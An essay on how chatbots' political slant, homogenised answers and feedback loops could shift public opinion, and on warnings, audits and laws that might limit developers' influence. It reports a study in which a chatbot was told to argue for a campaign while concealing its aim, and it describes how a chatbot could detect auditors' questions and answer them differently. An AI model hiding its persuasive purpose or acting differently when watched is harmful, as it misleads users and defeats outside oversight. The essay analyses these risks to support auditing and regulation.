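Competition protects people from slant only if rival chatbots answer differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a slogan, and collected 50 answers to each request. They used software to compare the answers' meanings. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical in meaning. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

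Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request share a subject and vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Even answers with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

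The original study also had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes some in several languages. The average similarity between answers was 0.657 for different people, 0.750 for different models and 0.857 for the same model asked repeatedly. Switching chatbots therefore brings more variety than asking the same one again, but less than asking another person. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that this similarity measure depends heavily on text length, so the gap between people and models may be partly an artefact.

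*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that texts people write with AI also become more alike in style, even when they use models from different companies. But *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

People's ideas can become more alike without anyone noticing. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment that compared ChatGPT with a different creativity tool. Ideas from different people were more alike when they used ChatGPT, although each person's own ideas were just as varied. They also cite research in which essays by people who had used a chatbot remained more alike after they went back to writing without it.

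None of this shows that political opinions are converging. Two chatbots can both compare time to a river and still recommend opposite candidates, as OpenAI's and xAI's models did before the midterms. Buyl and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, tested 19 models and found that models reflect their creators' ideologies.

### Three ways opinion could change

Similar chatbots could move everyone in one direction, while different ones could divide people into camps. A chatbot that adapts to each user could leave people with no shared account of the facts. Suppose that half the voters in a city are tenants and half are landlords, and that 70% of tenants and 30% of landlords support rent control:

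| Outcome | Tenants in favour | Landlords in favour | All voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone uses a chatbot | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| One slant moves everyone | 75% | 35% | 55% |
| Each camp has its own chatbot | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone gets a private answer | 70% | 30% | 50% |

If a chatbot's slant moves all voters in the same direction, its developer could decide a referendum. If each side uses its own chatbot, the overall result stays the same, but compromise becomes harder. If chatbots privately give people different answers, votes might not change, but two voters who both support a measure may believe different things about what it would do. A newspaper could not easily correct their mistakes, because it wouldn't know what each of them had read. A poll of overall support would detect the first of these effects but miss the other two.

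ChatGPT is the dominant chatbot and most models lean left of centre, so chatbots could shift many users' opinions in the same direction. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how users could instead split into rival camps. It cites an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accurate answers. If each developer then trained its model on its own users' ratings, the models would move further apart and attract even more one-sided audiences.

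For each model they tested, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. The two copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of 160 new political questions, depending on the model. With gentler training, which was tested on two models, the figure was only 3% to 4%. The researchers did not compare copies trained on the same feedback, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the average lean always matched the audience's.

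The researchers chose such one-sided audiences as a stress test, not as an estimate of real ones. A developer can limit the divergence by training its model on ratings from a mixed population. In a test with one small model, this cut the share of differing answers from 31.9% to 3.8%.

Training can also teach a model to answer users differently depending on their politics. When the researchers used balanced feedback but told the models each user's party, a Mistral model learned to answer Democrats and Republicans differently on 19% to 24% of questions, while a Qwen model did so on only 3% to 4%. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that today's models already adapt to a user's stated ideology. But memory had only a slight effect in the audit of real ChatGPT accounts, so people of different politics probably still get mostly the same answers from ChatGPT.

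### Reasons to expect less concentration

People can switch chatbots, and the growth of Gemini and Claude shows that many are willing to try another. But users have no reason to leave over a slant they haven't noticed. In the experiment on model choice that Törnberg and colleagues cite, 71% of participants went back to a model they had preferred before. New competitors also need a lot of money for data and computing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that popular chatbots collect more data, which helps their developers build better models and attract more users.

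Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit developers' control. If a library runs its own copy, the developer cannot change that copy's answers the night before an election. But the copy keeps any slant from its training, and having more models to choose from doesn't guarantee more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 open-weight models and found that 90.2% of the answers compared time to a river. That share was even larger than for the 15 newer models, all of them from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

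Other sources are probably the most important limit on chatbots' influence today, since almost nobody relies mainly on chatbots for news, but those sources may become weaker. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that if people read a chatbot's summary instead of the original site, publishers will lose advertising income and charities such as Wikipedia's will lose donations. Some may then stop publishing. A city whose last local paper closed would lose both an alternative to chatbots and the reporting they draw on.

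The experiment with warnings of political bias suggests that users also resist persuasion when they recognise it, but this offers them little protection when a chatbot leaves out evidence.

Developers also have a commercial reason to seem fair. Supporters of both major American parties use chatbots, so OpenAI would risk losing many customers if ChatGPT openly supported one side. Newspapers provide some evidence that such incentives affect political slant. In a 2010 study of American dailies, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that a newspaper's slant depended considerably on its readers' politics and very little on its owner.

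But if a chatbot's users are mostly conservative or mostly liberal, the incentive to keep them as customers could also lead its developer to cater to their views, which would encourage rival political camps. The incentive also gives developers little reason to avoid a slant that customers don't notice or care about, such as one on how governments should regulate AI. And an owner who values political influence more than profit may accept losing some customers.

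### Could chatbots fix today's opinions in place?

Some researchers worry that chatbots could preserve existing opinions even if no developer intends it. Models learn from text that people write, and people now write with the help of earlier models. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) sets out a mathematical theory of this loop. Each time a model learns from a limited sample of text, rare ideas can disappear by chance. People and ranking software then select which AI-written text gets published and seen, which determines what later models learn from.

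*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a related loop between a chatbot and its users. Suppose many tenants tell a chatbot that rent control lowers all rents, and the developer trains the next version on their conversations. The new version repeats the claim, and the tenants take this as independent confirmation. They become more confident and say so in later conversations. The developer trains on those too, so in effect everyone keeps counting the same evidence as new.

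In the researchers' mathematical model, a chatbot and its users, N in all, try to estimate some quantity. Each user keeps collecting evidence of her own. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

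Below that threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

The result depends heavily on how trust changes as the group grows. With a million users and λ₁ still at 0.1, beliefs would lock in even if people gave the chatbot just over a hundred-thousandth of the weight they gave themselves, which is hard to believe. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the chatbot instead gave all its users a combined weight of 1, regardless of their number, λ₁ would be 1 / (N − 1), and beliefs would lock in only if λ₂ > 1, meaning that people trusted the chatbot more than themselves.

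The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with different opinions. The simulated people repeatedly consulted another copy, which presented itself as an expert but only summarised what they had told it. After 200 rounds, almost all of them held similar and fairly extreme views. But the researchers had told them how much to trust the expert and had given them no new outside evidence. Real people may also behave differently from language models.

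Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 real-world conversations from a year of use of a free site that offered OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Its trend turned downward after each of three model updates, consistent with the hypothesis. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

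The researchers do not know what caused the drops, and something else may have changed at the same time as the models. They also measured which concepts people mentioned, not what people believed. A user who starts asking only about housing has narrower conversations but may hold the same opinions as before.

Opinions could also shift without any retraining of the AI system. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who communicate through a fixed, biased AI system. If the system slightly alters each message, the bias can grow as people respond to one another's altered opinions.

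Neither kind of loop has to continue forever, because people check facts and learn from events, and developers can add new reporting to the training text or change how a model answers in post-training. To find out whether the loop matters in practice, Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers randomly alter chatbots' answers through a browser extension and follow the users over time. They also suggest that AI companies could run larger and longer experiments on their own chatbots.

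## What can limit developers' influence?

In experiments, warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them cuts its persuasive effect roughly in half. But warnings can make people reject accurate answers too, so it matters whether anyone can tell which answers are slanted. Outsiders can detect many changes to a model, but they can't confirm which instructions an app gives it. Most of the laws in force in December 2026 target harms other than developers' influence on public opinion.

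### Labels and warnings

A label or warning aims to make users believe slanted answers less, or change their minds less often after reading them, but it doesn't stop a developer from slanting answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of notice on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

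Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably had little effect because at least 98% of each group already knew they were talking to an AI. Even among those who saw no label, 30% later remembered seeing one.

People who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A developer that wanted to slant its answers would therefore have good reason to hide that it was doing so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of such instructions should be binding and open to audit.

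A general warning doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, because a school, a newspaper or a government can give it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. They told some participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view on housing in the first experiment and on one of 15 political topics in the second.

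Warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was small in absolute terms, averaging 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning.

Other warnings have failed. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, some people read that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced, but this did not make ChatGPT less persuasive. Warnings also made no difference in the experiments with slanted writing assistants. The wording may partly explain why some warnings worked, since those mentioned a motive to persuade and not just a risk of bias. People may also find an argument harder to dismiss when they write it themselves.

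The successful warnings appeared just before a single conversation. Someone who sees the same banner every day may stop noticing it.

### When warnings weaken accurate answers

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* shows that warning people about a chatbot's political bias can make it less persuasive. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to correct economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. Among people who saw no warning, 34.4% abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The people who read this warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing more than the others.

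Every fact in that warning was accurate, but the researchers chose the facts according to the reader's party. Democrats read that OpenAI's chief executive had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, while Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. A politician contradicted by a chatbot could use the same method to turn supporters against it.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how common slanted answers are. Suppose 1,000 people change their minds after talking to a chatbot, 900 because of accurate answers and 100 because of slanted ones. A warning that halved both numbers would spare 50 people a false impression but leave 450 without a correction. It would be worthwhile only if each false impression did more than nine times as much harm as each correction did good.

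Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which suggests that their warning did not simply make people reject everything. But they did not test whether the warning makes accurate corrections less persuasive. Attaching a warning only to slanted answers would avoid this problem, but someone would first have to identify those answers.

### Published rules and internal controls

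Developers have the most direct control over whether answers lean to one side. Publishing a system prompt takes little effort and lets outsiders test it, as The New York Times did with Grok's. Anthropic has also published the questions and scoring method from its test of political even-handedness. In April 2026, it reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Others can repeat the test, but running it through the API doesn't capture any effects of the app's memory and search.

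Nobody outside the company can confirm that a published prompt is the one in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about changes to models already in service. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering users is the one described in its safety documents. All nine use dated or numbered version names, but only two publish a central list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it more than once.

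Companies' election policies mostly restrict people outside the company. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI bans political advertisements on ChatGPT and forbids customers to use its products for mass campaign messages. OpenAI promised the advertising ban for "this cycle", so it could drop the ban before the next election. For its own conduct, it points to its published rules and its own test for political bias.

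A chatbot could also tell users which side it favours when it criticises their view. Pradhan and colleagues found that models rarely do this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests that such disclosure might make users more cautious, but they disclosed a campaign's instructions, not a model's own leaning. Some users might treat the model's opinion as a recommendation. Anthropic avoids that risk by asking Claude, by default, not to share its opinions on contested political issues.

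Internal controls determine who can change a prompt. A company can record who makes each change and require a second person to approve it, though this makes changes somewhat slower. After the unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025, xAI promised stricter reviews, but in July outdated code affected Grok's posts for about 16 hours. Even strict controls can stop only employees who lack permission, so they can't prevent an owner from approving a slanted prompt.

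Public input could make the rules depend less on a few employees. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the resulting principles. It showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, but the two models reflected similar political opinions. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the same non-profit and two think tanks to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

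Ghosh and colleagues object that even when a company publishes its rules, a small group inside the company writes them, and they then apply to users of every culture. A public vote would let more people decide, but a rule that most Americans support may still not suit other Americans or people in other countries.

### How an audit detects a change

An auditor who regularly repeats the same inputs can notice a change that the developer hasn't announced. The most sensitive methods work through the API, where users can often set a model's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At a very low temperature, a model almost always picks the word with the highest score. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for inputs that leave two words almost tied for the highest score, because a tiny change to the model or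 its prompt can then change which word the model picks.

Suppose that two words are exactly tied, and that a new system prompt raises the score of one by 0.02. If no other word is in contention, the model will now choose that word with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.02/T))

where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probability rises from 50% to only 50.5%, and an auditor would need tens of thousands of repeats to notice. At T = 0.01, it rises to 88%, which a few dozen repeats would reveal.

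The researchers send random inputs three times each and keep those whose outputs differ. For most of the commercial APIs they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that needs no inside access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that an auditor can detect even a single step of further training if the API also reveals the probabilities behind each word. But outsiders monitor few APIs for changes.

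These methods show that something has changed, but not what. The cause could be a political instruction, a new safety filter or different computer hardware. To find a slant, the auditor has to compare answers to political questions from before and after the change. Suppose 50% of a chatbot's answers about rent control leaned against it before, and 60% do now. With 50 answers from each period, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three; with 400 from each, less than one time in 100.

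Personalisation makes such a slant much harder to find. If the developer slants the answers for only one user in ten, the average gap shrinks from ten points to one, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers. An auditor who suspected that landlords were the target could compare them with tenants, but a new test account has no history to show whether its owner is a landlord or a tenant. Auditors can recruit volunteers with real accounts, as Princeton's researchers did before the midterms, but this costs more and puts the volunteers' private conversations at risk. Consumer apps also generally don't let users set the temperature, which rules out the method based on tied words.

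Developers can also obstruct an audit. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict testing, or that ban competitive uses in ways that could discourage it. They propose legal protection for tests in the public interest. A dishonest developer could also build a chatbot that detects an auditor's questions, as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests, and gives balanced answers only to those. Even when an auditor does find a lean, people disagree about what standard of fairness to judge it by.

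### Showing several viewpoints

Showing several answers to the same question gives users a chance to notice a slant, and the slant of one answer may partly offset that of another. Ghosh and colleagues propose replacing the single assistant with several characters side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact-checker. A related design asks users to commit to a position before they see the AI's counterarguments, so that they think for themselves first.

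Researchers have mostly used automated scores or expert ratings, rather than tests with ordinary users, to evaluate systems that offer several viewpoints. In one experiment that did involve users, Song and colleagues found that a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. If the agents in a system meant to offer several viewpoints all run on one company's model and share its slant, their apparent agreement could make that slant more persuasive.

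Showing answers from different companies' models would give better protection, at least where those models disagree. But reading several answers would take longer, and speed is the main reason people give for using AI. The interface's designers must also decide which views to include, since presenting a baseless claim beside a well-supported one can mislead people.

### What the law requires

No law in the table below directly forbids a developer to slant political answers.

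| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025, with fines since August 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must make clear that they are AI |
| EU Digital Services Act | Extra duties for ChatGPT begin by January 2027 | OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections |
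| California's bot disclosure law | In force since July 2019 | No posing as a human to influence a vote |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish plans for catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |

The AI Act's ban on manipulation sounds the most relevant. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it applies only if four conditions hold together:

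1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or in fact do so, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

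A secret instruction to argue against rent control might meet the first three conditions. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate users. The guidelines also draw on consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions, as selective emphasis could.

The fourth condition is the main obstacle, because the guidelines mostly discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Changing someone's vote doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives political targeting as an example of something that could affect citizens significantly without causing "significant harm".

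The guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to reason and emotion but must include an explanation of the system's objectives and how it works, according to DLA Piper (2025). Persuasion through a hidden instruction does not meet this requirement. However, the guidelines are not binding (Paul, Weiss, *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*), so a court could interpret the ban differently.

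The Digital Services Act may do more to expose a slant. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT would have the duties of a very large search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI will have to pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

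It is unclear how far these duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a system related to search. Researchers will have a right to publicly accessible data, but most conversations are private. Vetted researchers can request more data if they are studying risks to society. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

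Competition law can limit how widely one developer's influence spreads. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts dominant "gatekeepers" and covers search engines, but does not list generative AI as a separate category. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's new status makes it conceivable that OpenAI could be designated a gatekeeper, though the company would have to meet further tests. In the United States, a judge found that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly, and in September 2025 barred it from signing exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini. Google appealed in January 2026. Such measures can help rivals reach users, but they don't make any chatbot fairer, and rivals may share the same slant or cater to partisan audiences.

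American state laws don't restrict most political slant in chatbots' answers. California's bot disclosure law doesn't cover a chatbot that openly identifies itself as AI, however one-sided its answers are. Another California law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its whistleblower protections focus on such risks, so they might not help an employee who reported a secret political instruction.

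### Free speech and government control

A law requiring neutral answers would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a government may not force a social media company to change its selection of posts to achieve a balance the government prefers. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech.

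Courts can block even laws that only require disclosure. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. By analogy, courts might be more likely to uphold a rule that made developers publish their system prompts than one that made them give an opinion on what counts as biased.

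In 1949, US regulators adopted the fairness doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, partly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. Regulators abandoned it in 1987, arguing that it led stations to avoid controversy. The legal argument for a similar rule for chatbots would be weaker, because chatbots don't depend on scarce frequencies. Under such a rule, developers could also avoid controversy by making their chatbots refuse political questions.

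A government that can punish developers for political slant can also use the threat of punishment to make them slant chatbots in its favour. China does this openly through its rules, and critics fear that the US order on "woke AI" will have a milder version of the same effect. A law could avoid much of this danger by requiring developers to keep a dated record of every system prompt and show it to independent auditors, without dictating what chatbots say about issues such as rent control. Officials might still favour friendly auditors, but this would be harder if researchers with different politics and funding sources all had the same access.
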